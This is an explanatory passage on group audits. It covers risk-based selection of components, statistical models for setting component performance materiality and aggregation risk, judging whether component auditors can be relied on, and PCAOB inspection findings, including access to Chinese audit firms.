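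An auditor who would normally examine 25 invoices to test a control would need 400 to test the sixteen companies separately, but only 25 to test them together.

The saving depends on the companies being alike. A *common control* is one that management intends to operate in the same way in several companies. To decide whether a control qualifies, the IAASB suggests asking whether head office designed it and requires companies to use it unchanged, whether the people who carry it out have similar duties and abilities, and whether it relies on the same software with the same settings. In its example, every company reviews overdue customer debts each month, but if the lists of debts come from different programs, the auditor may have to treat the reviews as different controls.

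Suppose the auditor is wrong and one of the sixteen companies lets its manager bypass the control. If the companies issue equal numbers of invoices and the auditor picks 25 at random, the chance that none comes from that company is (15/16)^25, or about 20%. Even a sample that includes the company will typically contain only one or two of its invoices. Such a sample is reasonable evidence about a system that all sixteen share, but weak evidence about any one of them.

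Central testing also covers only the centre's records. The Polish office can show that it invoiced an order correctly, but the order may have come from a salesman in Portugal, and only local evidence will show that the customer exists. The group auditor might therefore test the sales centrally and ask a component auditor to carry out a few specific procedures in Portugal. Component auditors may also help test the centre. If they find more failures of a control than the group auditor expected, the group auditor may have to extend the work at individual companies.

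If the sales companies have no common system, the auditor can select some of them for testing. It may also use *substantive analytical procedures*, which means estimating what a total should be and deciding how large a difference from that estimate needs investigating. A casual comparison of this year's sales with last year's is less likely to be enough than it used to be. ICAEW told its members in 2024 that group-level analytical procedures were no longer necessarily enough for components previously classed as non-significant, and that their main use was now to find signs of risk.

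### The American rule

The PCAOB's AS 2101 is close to the revised international method. The lead auditor assesses the risks that each location or business unit poses to the consolidated accounts, and gives more attention to those with more risk. AS 2101 has no category of significant components and no percentage threshold. The factors it lists include the nature and amount of a location's assets and transactions, how far the company centralises its records, and how well management supervises people with delegated authority. The lead auditor must also consider whether locations share a risk that could add up to a material misstatement. The lead auditor would select Singapore for audit work because of its assets, and the sixteen sales companies because of their shared risk.

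### If the risk assessment is wrong

One objection to the new method is that it depends on the auditor's list of risks. If the group auditor in Germany wrongly judges the US company's pension obligations to be low-risk and leaves them off the list, they may well go unchecked. A full audit of a large subsidiary gives some protection against such mistakes, because people who test all the US figures may find a problem that nobody predicted.

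Those who commented on the 2020 draft broadly supported the new method, but several made a version of this objection. They thought a group auditor could assess the risks alone in a group of similar businesses, mostly in one country and with good controls, but that in a large and complex group it might miss risks visible only locally and then do too little about them. They also expected firms to plan very differently for similar groups, because the draft had no defined structure for choosing components. The 15% threshold was crude, but two firms applying it could at least get the same answer.

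The IAASB responded partly by rewriting the standard to stress how important component auditors are, including in assessing risk. The group auditor must also evaluate whether its evidence adequately supports its risk assessment, and do more work if it does not. This requirement helps when the auditor knows it has little information about a subsidiary, but it helps much less when the auditor is confident and mistaken.

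An older rule gives firmer protection by requiring auditors to perform *substantive procedures* (tests that look directly for misstatements) on every material balance, class of transactions and disclosure, whatever risks they have assessed. So the group auditor must test the 1 billion euros of cash even if it considers the treasury company safe, and a plan that covered only the 400 million held elsewhere could not support the total. Protection is looser for revenue because no rule fixes how much of a balance the auditor must cover. Testing the companies in Germany, the United States and Brazil would cover 80% of revenue and leave out 800 million euros in the small companies.

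The same rule does little about missing figures. A small sales company with an unrecorded loan looks unimportant by size, and the group accounts contain no balance to test. The earlier standard would probably have missed the loan in most years too, although an auditor who selected different small companies each year might eventually have reached the company. The IAASB dropped the requirement to vary the selection. It suggests choosing companies somewhat unpredictably, which may help against fraud, and its separate standard on fraud requires some unpredictability in the auditor's tests generally.

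Some commenters also feared that the new method would make component auditors less sceptical. The concern seems reasonable for narrow assignments. If the group auditor asks the Singapore firm only for a letter confirming the bank balance, that firm has little reason to wonder why a group would leave 600 million euros in one place. A forged letter, like the one at the Italian dairy company Parmalat, could fully satisfy the request. The IAASB concluded that it had dealt with the concern by changing the standard's structure and clarifying its wording on component auditors, but whether it has depends on what group auditors write in their instructions.

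Most firms first used the new method on 2024 accounts, so inspectors could begin reviewing the results only in 2025. ICAEW, which announced updated guidance on scoping in August 2025, expected auditors who already chose components entirely by risk to be well placed for the change (*Auditing groups*, 2025). Auditors who had relied on size thresholds have more to learn, because they have had the least practice at the risk assessment on which the whole plan now depends.

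## Setting materiality for each part of the group

When the group auditor asks a Brazilian firm to audit the Brazilian subsidiary's figures, that firm needs to know how small an error to look for. This limit, called the subsidiary's *component performance materiality*, has to be below the group's performance materiality of 7.5 million euros because errors can add up across subsidiaries.

The lower limit is meant to reduce *aggregation risk*, the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality for the accounts as a whole. Every audit has some of this risk, but a group audit has more, because several companies contribute to a figure such as stock and auditors can miss some misstatement in each.

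### What the rule requires

Paragraph 35 of ISA 600 requires component performance materiality to be lower than the group's whenever auditors test a figure separately in different components. The IAASB sets no minimum reduction, so a limit of 7.4 million euros for Brazil would satisfy the wording. Limits can differ between components, need not be proportional shares of the group's limit, and may add up to more than that limit.

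Under the guidance, a component's limit should ordinarily be lower when the figures are spread over more components, and it can be close to the group's limit when one component makes up most of the group. The auditor also considers any risks specific to the component, such as unusual transactions, and errors found there in earlier audits. Some items, such as payments to directors, may need a lower limit than the rest of the component.

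For minority stakes, the auditor may take the ownership share into account. If the German parent owns 30% of a joint venture, an error of 10 million euros in the venture's profit changes the group's profit by only 3 million.

Under the earlier ISA 600, each component could have two figures, a component materiality and a lower component performance materiality. ICAEW's *Materiality in the Audit of Financial Statements*, a guide to the earlier rules, shows how the lower figure could still be too high. Suppose group performance materiality is 80% of group materiality. If the auditor sets component materiality at 90% of group materiality, and component performance materiality at 90% of that, the latter is 81% of group materiality, which is above group performance materiality. The revised standard keeps only component performance materiality. The IAASB said this was to avoid confusion with the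 materiality that an auditor uses for a subsidiary's own accounts.

Commenters on the draft also asked for more guidance or examples. The IAASB left worked examples out of the standard because auditors might think it was endorsing a particular method. According to the Journal of Accountancy, American standards do not give specific thresholds either. Auditors therefore have to find their own method.

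### What a lower limit costs

Lower limits mean more testing. A committee of European audit regulators, CEAOB (2022), illustrates this with a common formula for sample sizes. If the auditor expects no errors, it reduces to:

number of items to test = amount to be tested × confidence factor / limit

The confidence factor rises with the assurance the auditor wants. For a balance of 200 million euros and a factor of 2, the auditor must test 40 items if the limit is 10 million euros and 80 if it is 5 million.

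For the Brazilian subsidiary's 600 million euros of revenue, the same formula gives a sample of 160 items at the group's limit of 7.5 million and about 410 at a limit of 2.9 million. Auditors would usually test fewer, because they also get evidence from controls and analytical procedures, but the ratio between the two numbers is a fair guide to the relative cost.

The limit also affects which unexplained differences auditors have to investigate. In another CEAOB example, a company reports payroll costs of 80 million euros and the auditor expects 81.8 million. An auditor with a limit of 2 million can accept the 1.8 million difference, but one with a limit of 1.5 million has to investigate it.

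### Ten equal components

A simple model shows why the component limits can add up to more than the group limit. In it, a group has ten equal components and a limit of T. After each team finishes its work, some net error remains undetected in its component. The model assumes this error is random and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, so it is equally likely to overstate or understate profit. Each team tests until there is only a 5% chance that the remaining error overstates profit by more than the component's limit, L.

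In a normal distribution, 5% of outcomes are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation of each component's error is therefore:

σ = L / 1.645

If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

variance of the total error = 10σ²

standard deviation of the total error = √10 × σ = 3.16σ

Suppose the group auditor lets every team work to the full group limit, so that L = T. The total error then has a standard deviation of 3.16 × T / 1.645, or 1.92T. An overstatement of T is 0.52 standard deviations above zero, so the chance that the total error exceeds T is about 30%, even though every team worked to a 5% risk.

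To bring the group's risk back to 5%, the total error must have a standard deviation of T / 1.645. Each component therefore needs a limit of T / √10, or 0.316T, and the ten limits add up to 3.16T. This total can safely exceed T because the ten errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction. Some components will overstate profit while others understate it, so their errors partly cancel.

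If the auditor gave each component T / 10, the chance of exceeding T would be about one in ten million. Few audits need nearly that much assurance, and the teams would test more than three times as many items to get it.

### When the errors are related

The calculation assumes that errors in different parts of the group are independent of each other, which is often doubtful. If head office issues an unclear policy on when to record a sale, every subsidiary may misread it in the same way. Managers in several countries may have the same bonus scheme, or auditors from one network may all use a testing method with the same weakness.

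If each pair of components has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the sum has an extra term for each pair. Ten components make 45 pairs, and each pair adds 2ρσ²:

variance of the total error = 10σ² + 90ρσ² = 10σ² × (1 + 9ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 28σ² instead of 10σ². If each component still has a limit of 0.316T, the total error has a standard deviation of about 1.02T, and the chance that it exceeds T is about 16%. The table gives the results for other correlations.

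| Correlation between errors | Risk of exceeding T with limits of 0.316T | Component limit that restores 5% | Sum of the ten limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.316T | 3.16T |
| 0.05 | 9% | 0.263T | 2.63T |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.189T | 1.89T |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.135T | 1.35T |
| 1 | 30% | 0.100T | T |

With perfect correlation, the ten components behave like one large component, so errors never cancel and only limits of T / 10 hold the risk at 5%. Most of the increase in risk happens at low correlations. A correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the risk, yet it would be very hard to notice.

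The calculation also assumes that errors average zero, but managers usually have more reason to overstate profit than to understate it. Suppose each component's undetected error averages an overstatement of 0.05T, about a sixth of its limit, and the errors are otherwise independent. The average total overstatement is then 0.5T, and the risk that the total exceeds T rises from 5% to about 20%.

Auditors cannot measure these correlations or averages directly, because they depend on errors that nobody has detected. They can only judge how much the components have in common, and this judgement probably affects the risk more than the choice of formula does.

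### Limits for the example group

The four parts of the example group with significant revenue differ greatly in size. One way to allow for this is to assume that errors arise independently on each invoice. The variance of a component's error then grows in proportion to its revenue, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of revenue. Each component's limit is therefore the group's 7.5 million euros multiplied by the square root of the component's share of revenue. Brazil has 15% of revenue, so its limit is 7.5 × √0.15, or 2.9 million euros.

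The table compares this with two alternatives, a simple proportional split and a square-root split based on assets.

| Part of the group | Proportional to revenue (million euros) | Square root of revenue (million euros) | Square root of assets (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German parent | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| US subsidiary | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Brazilian subsidiary | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Sixteen small companies, as one population | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
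| Singapore treasury company | almost zero | almost zero | 3.4 |
| Total | 7.5 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

The square-root limits add up to about twice the group's limit, but the risk is still 5% because the squares of the limits add up to the square of 7.5 million. Any set of limits that meets that condition gives the same risk under this model.

The 5% is the chance that undetected errors exceed performance materiality. The chance that they exceed the full materiality of 10 million is about 1.4%, which leaves some room for errors that auditors find and the company declines to correct.

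The limit for the small companies is 3.4 million rather than the full 7.5 million because their sales are only one of four parts of the group's revenue, and the other three have errors of their own. If the auditor used 7.5 million for the small companies and left the other limits unchanged, the risk would rise from 5% to about 11%. Auditors can usually work to the full 7.5 million when they test a balance as a single population, as they can with the sixteen companies' sales, but here it is clearly suitable only if they can test all the group's revenue together.

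The rule gives no sensible limit for the Singapore treasury company. If the company had 4 million euros of revenue, or 0.1% of the group's, its limit would be about 240,000 euros, 0.04% of the cash it holds. If it had no revenue, its limit would be zero.

Weighting by assets gives Singapore a more reasonable limit of 3.4 million. If the auditor added this to the revenue-based limits without reducing them, the risk would be about 7%, so recalculating all the limits would be better.

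Even a well-chosen limit does little about the main risk in Singapore, which is a fictitious bank account. The normal model describes many small errors that partly cancel, but a fictitious account is one large error. Any limit in the table is low enough to expose 600 million euros of missing cash, provided the auditor has genuine evidence from the bank.

### Other ways to divide the limit

*Component Materiality for Group Audits* (Steven Glover and three co-authors, Journal of Accountancy, 2008) proposed a simpler method that auditors still use. The auditor multiplies the group's overall materiality by a number that depends on how many components are in the audit, and the result is the most that the components' limits may add up to. *Planning and Materiality in Group Audits Demystified* (Whitlock and Williams, 2026), a set of slides for an ICAEW webinar, reproduces the table of multiples.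 The last column below adds the square root of the number of components, which is the multiple in the independent model for equal components.

| Number of components | Published multiple | Square root of the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3–4 | 2.0 | 1.7–2.0 |
| 5–6 | 2.5 | 2.2–2.4 |
| 10–14 | 3.5 | 3.2–3.7 |
| 20–25 | 4.5 | 4.5–5.0 |
| 41–50 | 6.0 | 6.4–7.1 |

The numbers are close, although Glover and colleagues reached them differently. In their method, a component "fails" if an error larger than its limit remains after the audit. With five components and a 5% chance of failure in each, they find the smallest number of failures that the group will exceed no more than 2% of the time. That number is two, since the chance of three or more is only 0.12%. Dividing the five components by two gives the multiple of 2.5. With group materiality of $5 million, the component limits total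 $12.5 million, or $2.5 million each, so two components with errors exactly at their limits would just reach the group's $5 million.

Under this method, a small change in the accepted group risk can make the multiple jump, because the number of failures must be a whole number. The chance of two or more failures among five components is 2.26%, so if the auditor accepted a group risk of 2.5% instead of 2%, the permitted number of failures would fall to one and the multiple would double to 5. Every component could then have the full group materiality. Glover and colleagues reject that outcome because there would be about a 23% chance of a material error in at least one component. They partly address the problem by publishing rounded, somewhat conservative multiples based on a range of assumptions.

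Glover and colleagues also say that the model leaves out errors that are systematic across components, and small errors in many components that add up to a material amount. They argue that effective group-wide controls and good communication between audit teams reduce both dangers, and that auditors should reconsider the limits if they suspect a heightened risk of fraud. This is reasonable, but it means that the multiples are least reliable for groups with weak controls, which need protection most.

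The auditor then has to divide the total among the components. Glover and colleagues suggest doing so in proportion to revenue or to its square root, then adjusting for risk. Each component must get less than the full group materiality, and the combined materiality of the largest components should stay within the multiple for that number of components. In one of their examples, the three largest components should share no more than 5.3 million dollars. A proportional split would give them 6.25 million and a square-root split about 5.5 million, so the auditor has to reduce their share under either method.

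The multiple for the example group's four parts is 2.0. Applying it to the 7.5 million working limit and sharing the result among the parts in proportion to the square root of their revenue gives limits of 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 and 3.4 million, almost the same as before. But Glover and colleagues designed the multiples for overall materiality, which is 10 million in the example, and under the older standards auditors then reduced the results further for performance materiality. An auditor who starts from 10 million and skips that reduction gets limits about a third higher. The chance that undetected errors exceed 10 million would then be about 5%, with no room left for known errors that the company does not correct.

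In *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, Stewart and Kinney (2013) noted that standards required component limits without explaining how to set them, and that firms' methods varied. Their model extends the audit risk model from one component to many. It is *Bayesian*, meaning that it starts from what the auditor already believes and updates this with evidence. It includes the group auditor's knowledge of group-wide controls and how the group is organised. It also allows for limits that the auditor cannot choose freely, for example because local law requires a separate audit of a subsidiary.

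Stewart and Kinney then look for the best set of limits on what they call an efficient materiality frontier. The normal model can illustrate the idea, although it is much simpler than theirs. Many sets of limits for the example group give a 5% risk, but they do not all require the same amount of testing. Using the sample-size formula with a factor of 2 and adding up the items for all 4 billion euros of revenue gives these totals:

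| Method | Items to test |
|---|---|
| Full 7.5 million limit everywhere (risk above 5%) | about 1,070 |
| Cheapest set of limits with a 5% risk | about 2,090 |
| Square root of revenue | about 2,100 |
| Equal limits of 3.75 million | about 2,130 |
| Proportional to revenue (risk about 0.1%) | about 4,270 |

The three methods that exactly meet the 5% target differ by about 2% in the work they require, so an auditor gains little by searching for the best split. A proportional split roughly doubles the work, but it might still be the right choice if the auditor thinks the errors are strongly related. Its limits add up to no more than 7.5 million, which holds the risk at 5% even if the errors are perfectly correlated.

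The illustration also shows that an outside constraint on one firm can allow higher limits elsewhere. Suppose the Brazilian firm must work to a limit of 1.5 million euros for the subsidiary's own accounts, and the group auditor can use that work. Brazil then adds less to the total risk, so the limits can rise from 4.7 to 5.0 million for Germany, from 3.8 to 4.0 million for the United States and from 3.4 to 3.6 million for the small companies, without raising the group's risk above 5%.

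Stewart and Kinney's numerical results suggest that group-level controls and structured subgroups of components are central to an efficient group audit. This seems plausible, because if head office reviews every subsidiary's figures closely, large errors are less likely to survive and the auditor needs less evidence from each company. But a Bayesian model depends on the auditor's initial beliefs, and an auditor who is too confident in head office's controls will set materiality too high for every component.

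### What firms use

The best description of firms' methods in this area is the *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. It examined the guidance of eight firms and the audit files of 32 companies, some years before the revised standard.

Three of the firms gave their teams no numerical guidance on component materiality and left it to professional judgement. Two gave ranges, 50–95% and 60–90% of group materiality, and the other three used a calculation based on the component's size and risk.

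Ranges like these can be suitable for groups with few components. In the independent model, two equal components can each have a limit of about 70% of the group's. But with ten equal components, limits at 50% would give a risk of about 15%, and limits at 90% would give about 28%. The FRC does not report how many components the audits had, so it is hard to know how often this happened.

The FRC found one file in which the team had set component materiality equal to the group's, and the same firm had itself found a component whose materiality was higher than the group's. Both are clear breaches of the rule. The FRC recommended that all firms provide guidance.

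An example in ICAEW's guide can be used to test whether a cap on the total is enough. Group materiality is 200,000 pounds and seven components need limits. One auditor, using judgement, sets limits that add up to 290% of group materiality. Another, following a rule that the total may not exceed three times group materiality, arrives at 296%. In a model that assumes independent errors, the risks are about 9% and 11% rather than 5%, partly because both auditors give about half of the total to two large components, so errors cancel less. If each component auditor works to 75% of its limit, the risks fall to about 4% and 5%. The limits therefore look acceptable only if component auditors work to these lower figures and the errors are independent.

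More recent advice leans towards judgement. Whitlock and Williams describe four approaches: dividing the group's limit by the number of components (which they say leads to over-auditing and "isn't logical"), sharing it in proportion to size, using a table or formula, and judging each component's risks. In their two worked examples, most components start at 70% or 80% of group performance materiality, and the auditor adjusts from there.

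In one of these examples, a software group, three operating companies have limits at 70% and a riskier French company has one at about 50%. Under the independent model, there is about a 10% risk that undetected errors exceed the group's working limit and about a 7% risk that they exceed full materiality. These risks are not alarming, but the 70% base level is clearly a rule of thumb, and it would be a poor one for a group with fifteen subsidiaries.

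Whitlock and Williams also give two companies in their other example, a holding company and a property company, the full group performance materiality, arguing that these add no further aggregation risk. This can make sense for a balance that only one company holds, such as a portfolio of buildings. It is harder to reconcile with the rule when other companies in the group hold the same kind of balance.

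Regulators and professional bodies in Britain still criticise how auditors set these limits. Whitlock and Williams summarise the regulators' and professional bodies' recent findings as "Set mechanically; aggregation risk ignored". The group auditor must now record the basis for each limit in the audit file, so an inspector can check whether the auditor considered how to set it.

### Which errors component auditors must report

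The group auditor must also give component auditors a threshold above which to report errors. It must be no higher than the amount the group auditor regards as *clearly trivial* to the group accounts. Errors below that amount, even added together, clearly would not have a material effect. The eight firms in the FRC review all set the amount at between 0 and 5% of overall materiality. For the example group, 5% is 500,000 euros.

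This reporting threshold may be too high for a group with so many small companies. If separate teams audited the sixteen sales companies and each found an error of 400,000 euros, none would have to report it. The errors could add up to 6.4 million euros, nearly two-thirds of materiality. A threshold of 100,000 euros would limit the unreported total to 1.6 million but would mean more paperwork.

Component auditors have to report errors above the threshold even if local managers have already corrected them. The IAASB added this requirement because an error corrected in one company may also exist in others. Reporting is one of the few practical defences against related errors. Without it, the group auditor would not see that an error had been corrected in Brazil.

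Reported errors may also mean that the limits have to change. The IAASB wants the group auditor and component auditors to keep talking during the audit, particularly if a component has more or larger errors than expected. It suggests the group auditor may involve component auditors in setting the limits, and may tell them the group's performance materiality so they can judge whether their own limit makes sense.

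A fall in the group's profit can have the same effect. If the example group earned 150 million euros instead of the expected 200 million, materiality at 5% of profit would fall to 7.5 million, and performance materiality to about 5.6 million. The old limits of 4.7 million or less would still be below the new group figure, so the auditor could keep them without breaking the rule. However, the risk that undetected errors exceed performance materiality would rise from 5% to about 11%. ICAEW advises auditors who work from forecast profits to consider setting component limits conservatively at the start, because component auditors may otherwise have to do more testing shortly before the group's reporting deadline.

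## Judging whether another auditor can be relied on

A limit of 2.9 million euros for the Brazilian subsidiary is useful only if the auditors in Brazil can find an error of that size and will report it. The group auditor has to judge this before assigning the work, relying mainly on written statements from the local firm's partners, what colleagues know of the firm, and what outside inspectors have found.

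### Checks before the work begins

Under ISA 600, the partner must determine that each component auditor has the skills and time to do its assigned tests. The IAASB suggests considering past experience with the firm, its knowledge of the industry and whether a regulator oversees it. The partner can also ask the firm's licensing authority, the subsidiary's managers and internal auditors, and colleagues who have worked with the firm.

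The group auditor has to judge whether the other firm is competent to do the particular work. The Singapore firm might audit shops and shipping companies very well but know little about how a treasury company pledges its deposits. The IAASB also suggests discussing the assessed risks with the component auditor, which is probably one of the better checks because a weak answer is hard to disguise. If the manager in Singapore proposes to verify 600 million euros by asking the treasurer for bank statements, the group auditor learns more about the manager's competence than any certificate would show.

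Even a skilled firm may be short of time. Local law may give the Brazilian firm until the summer to finish the subsidiary's own audit, but the group needs an answer in February, when the firm's staff are busy with other clients. The local firm's share of the fee, which the group auditor decides, also affects how many people it can afford to use. A partner who thinks a component auditor has too few people can ask that firm, or their own, to provide more.

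The partner is also responsible for making sure that component auditors know the ethical rules for the group audit and for confirming that they will comply. These rules can be stricter than those the local firm normally follows. For example, the Singapore firm may have helped the treasury company value its currency contracts. Local rules might allow that for the auditor of a small private company, while the rules for a listed group forbid it. The firm could then honestly believe that it is independent. The IAASB suggests that the group auditor consider whether component auditors need extra information or training on the rules.

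The standard is less strict about inspection results. If the partner receives information about a component auditor's inspections, from their own firm or elsewhere, they must decide how it bears on that auditor's competence. But looking up published inspection reports is only a suggested check, so a partner who never does so may not be breaking the rule.

In AS 2101, the PCAOB relies more on signed statements. Each other auditor must affirm in writing that its team has the knowledge, skill and ability to do its tasks. It must also state whether it complies with the American independence rules for this client, and whether it has policies that give reasonable assurance of compliance. A firm without such policies must describe how it checks its compliance. If circumstances change during the audit, the firm must update its statements. The lead auditor must also find out how much the firm knows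 about the American independence rules and how often it has applied them. This matters for a Brazilian firm with few clients listed in New York.

The lead auditor has to look into the industry experience and technical knowledge only of the other firm's staff who help with planning or supervision. For the junior staff who examine the invoices, it relies on the other firm's statement that they are qualified.

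A written statement is weak evidence when it comes from the firm whose reliability is in question. It may still help, because a local partner who has to sign something may check first, and because a false statement makes the firm easier to discipline. The lead auditor must investigate if it learns anything that contradicts a statement. But it may learn nothing. James Doty, then the PCAOB's chair, reported in 2011 that inspectors had found component auditors misrepresenting their work to the signing firm, according to Chen and Conaway (2022), in *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*

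The lead auditor has less evidence when a component auditor uses another firm in turn. If the Brazilian firm supervises an auditor in Argentina, for example, the PCAOB lets the Brazilian firm help the lead auditor check the Argentine firm's competence and independence and pass on the results. The lead auditor remains responsible for determining whether the Argentine firm is independent, but may know that firm only through the Brazilian one.

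### When the group auditor must do without the component auditor

The group auditor can still use a component auditor that has broken the independence rules if the firm has dealt with the breach as those rules allow. Paragraph 27 of ISA 600 also requires the group auditor to work without a firm if the group engagement partner has *serious concerns* about its cooperation, ethics, competence or available time.

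The IAASB defines serious concerns as those that, in the group auditor's judgement, cannot be overcome. Its examples of lesser concerns are that the firm lacks industry knowledge or works in a country where nobody actively oversees auditors. The group auditor may be able to make up for either by getting more involved in the firm's work or by testing some of the figures itself.

If nobody at the Singapore firm has audited a treasury company before, the group auditor could send a treasury specialist from Germany for two weeks and still use the firm. But if the local partner's wife is the company's treasurer, supervision would not solve the problem, and the group auditor would have to replace the firm or send its own staff to get the evidence.

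The definition leaves much to the partner's judgment, because a concern is serious only if the partner thinks extra supervision could not deal with it. Replacing a firm in January is expensive and awkward, so the partner has a reason to think supervision could. The main safeguard is that the group auditor must record why it considered each component auditor competent and able to spare the time, so that an inspector can compare those reasons with what happened.

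### What a shared brand proves

Each national firm in a network has its own partners, hires its own staff and answers to its own regulator, although many partners would feel safer if the Singapore firm belonged to their own network. The PCAOB inspects the national firms separately, and its reports dated December 2025 include one on KPMG's Spanish firm and one on PwC's Dutch firm.

Network membership can help the group auditor judge another auditor, because the network may require common training, audit methods and software, and may share the results of its quality checks with member firms. The IAASB allows the partner to rely on these requirements when judging competence. But it makes each firm responsible for its own quality system, which may mean adapting or adding to what the network provides.

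A common method means that the Brazilian team fills in the same forms as the German team, but the Brazilian team may still lack enough experienced people or a manager willing to challenge an important client. Doty said in 2011 that when a network firm signs the opinion, the audit should in theory be seamless and of consistently high quality, but that in practice "that is often not the case".

Two cases in Chen and Conaway support Doty. The PCAOB disciplined partners at PwC's Brazilian firm in 2017 over their audit of a subsidiary of Sara Lee, an American food company. In 2018 it disciplined partners at Deloitte's Mexican firm over a subsidiary of EZCORP, an American lender. Both companies had to correct their group accounts. On the day each announced this, Sara Lee's shares fell by 7% and EZCORP's by 5%.

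A network's brand may also give less protection than it seems to after a failure. One question in the Parmalat lawsuits was whether a network is liable for a member firm's audit.

### What inspectors find

The most useful public measure is the rate of *Part I.A deficiencies*, named after the part of the PCAOB's inspection report that lists them. An audit has one if the inspectors conclude that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. In 2025 it inspected 143 firms and reviewed parts of 780 audits, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The figures come from a PCAOB staff update of 22 October 2026.

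| Firms | Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| US firms of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms of the six global networks (Big Four, BDO, Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
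| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

Outside the United States, firms in global networks did much better than other firms, so belonging to a network is some evidence of quality. In 2025 the rate for these network firms was twice the rate for the networks' American firms, but in 2024 the two rates were almost the same. The gap opened because the American rate halved in one year, so it is evidence that quality varies within a network only if that fall was real.

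These averages also combine many countries and firms. A group auditor who wants to know about one firm in Singapore needs that firm's own report, which may cover only a few audits. Suppose inspectors looked at three of the firm's audits and found nothing wrong. A firm with deficiencies in 26% of its audits would get that result about 41% of the time (0.74³), and a firm with deficiencies in half its audits about 13% of the time (0.5³). The better firm is about three times as likely to get a clean report, so the report is useful but far from conclusive. It might also be three years old.

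The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), which surveys regulators each year, cautions that their inspections focus on risk and do not cover a representative sample of audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*. A 26% rate among inspected audits therefore probably overstates the rate among all audits.

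A deficiency does not mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an American audit industry body, reports that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, a correction of accounts already published. These were probably audits by the six largest firms, in which case about 40 of them had deficiencies. The low number of restatements is less reassuring than it looks, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds an error, and an auditor who did too little testing is less likely to find one.

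The PCAOB also leaves its criticisms of a firm's quality controls out of the public part of a report, and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems. A group auditor might want to know about those criticisms even more than about three individual audits, because they concern how the firm trains, staffs and supervises all its work.

### Countries closed to inspectors

For years the PCAOB had no inspection results for firms in some countries. American law subjects foreign auditors of US-listed companies to inspection on the same terms as American ones, but some governments refused to let inspectors in, citing legal conflicts and national sovereignty.

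China was the most important case. An American delegation discussed the oversight of auditors with Chinese regulators in July 2011, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but a decade later inspectors still could not work freely in mainland China or Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress unanimously passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bars a company's shares from trading in the United States if the PCAOB has been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the limit to two years. About 170 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings, according to Yiu in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records*.

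The threat seems to have worked. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry that let inspectors choose any audit of a US-listed company, interview anyone who had worked on it, see complete working papers and pass information to the SEC. Erica Williams, the board's chair at the time, called the agreement only a first step (PCAOB, 2022).

Inspectors tested the agreement that autumn. Yiu reported that two teams spent about seven weeks at the Hong Kong offices of PwC and KPMG, reading hundreds of working papers. The teams covered eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, according to Caproasia's *United States Accounting Board Secures Full Access to Inspect China Firms* (2022). On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *PCAOB Secures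 Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Audit Firms* (2022). Williams warned that this was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms, CFO Dive reported.

Williams was right to separate access from quality. The first inspection reports came out in May 2023 and found deficiencies, according to Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined China-based firms $7.9 million in total. Williams said in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* (2023) that investigators could not have brought the case against one of them, Shandong Haoxin, without complete access to documents and witnesses.

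By then, the PCAOB had inspected firms whose clients made up 99% of the market value of US-listed companies with mainland Chinese or Hong Kong auditors, but its inspectors had looked at only some of each firm's audits.

The arrangement was still in use in October 2026, when Demetrios Logothetis became the first PCAOB chair to visit mainland China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing on 14 October. Caixin reported that the American side repeated that it would not lower its inspection standards in China and that continued full access remained the key to cooperation. Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement at the time, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has said that the new PCAOB members will look into suspicions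 that China may be gaming the agreement, according to MLex's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*.

A Chinese subsidiary's audit firm now has an inspection record, but the agreement is between regulators and does not by itself entitle a German group auditor to see that firm's working papers.

### What changes when inspectors can visit

Because some countries refused PCAOB inspections, Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, could compare similar companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could and could not inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of having managed their reported profits. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors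 before the inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries that allowed inspections already had better auditors. The benefit also appeared in countries that already had an audit regulator.

These are indirect measures. Auditors who issue more warnings are more willing to report bad news, but they do not necessarily find more errors. The refusing countries may also have changed in other ways during the period.

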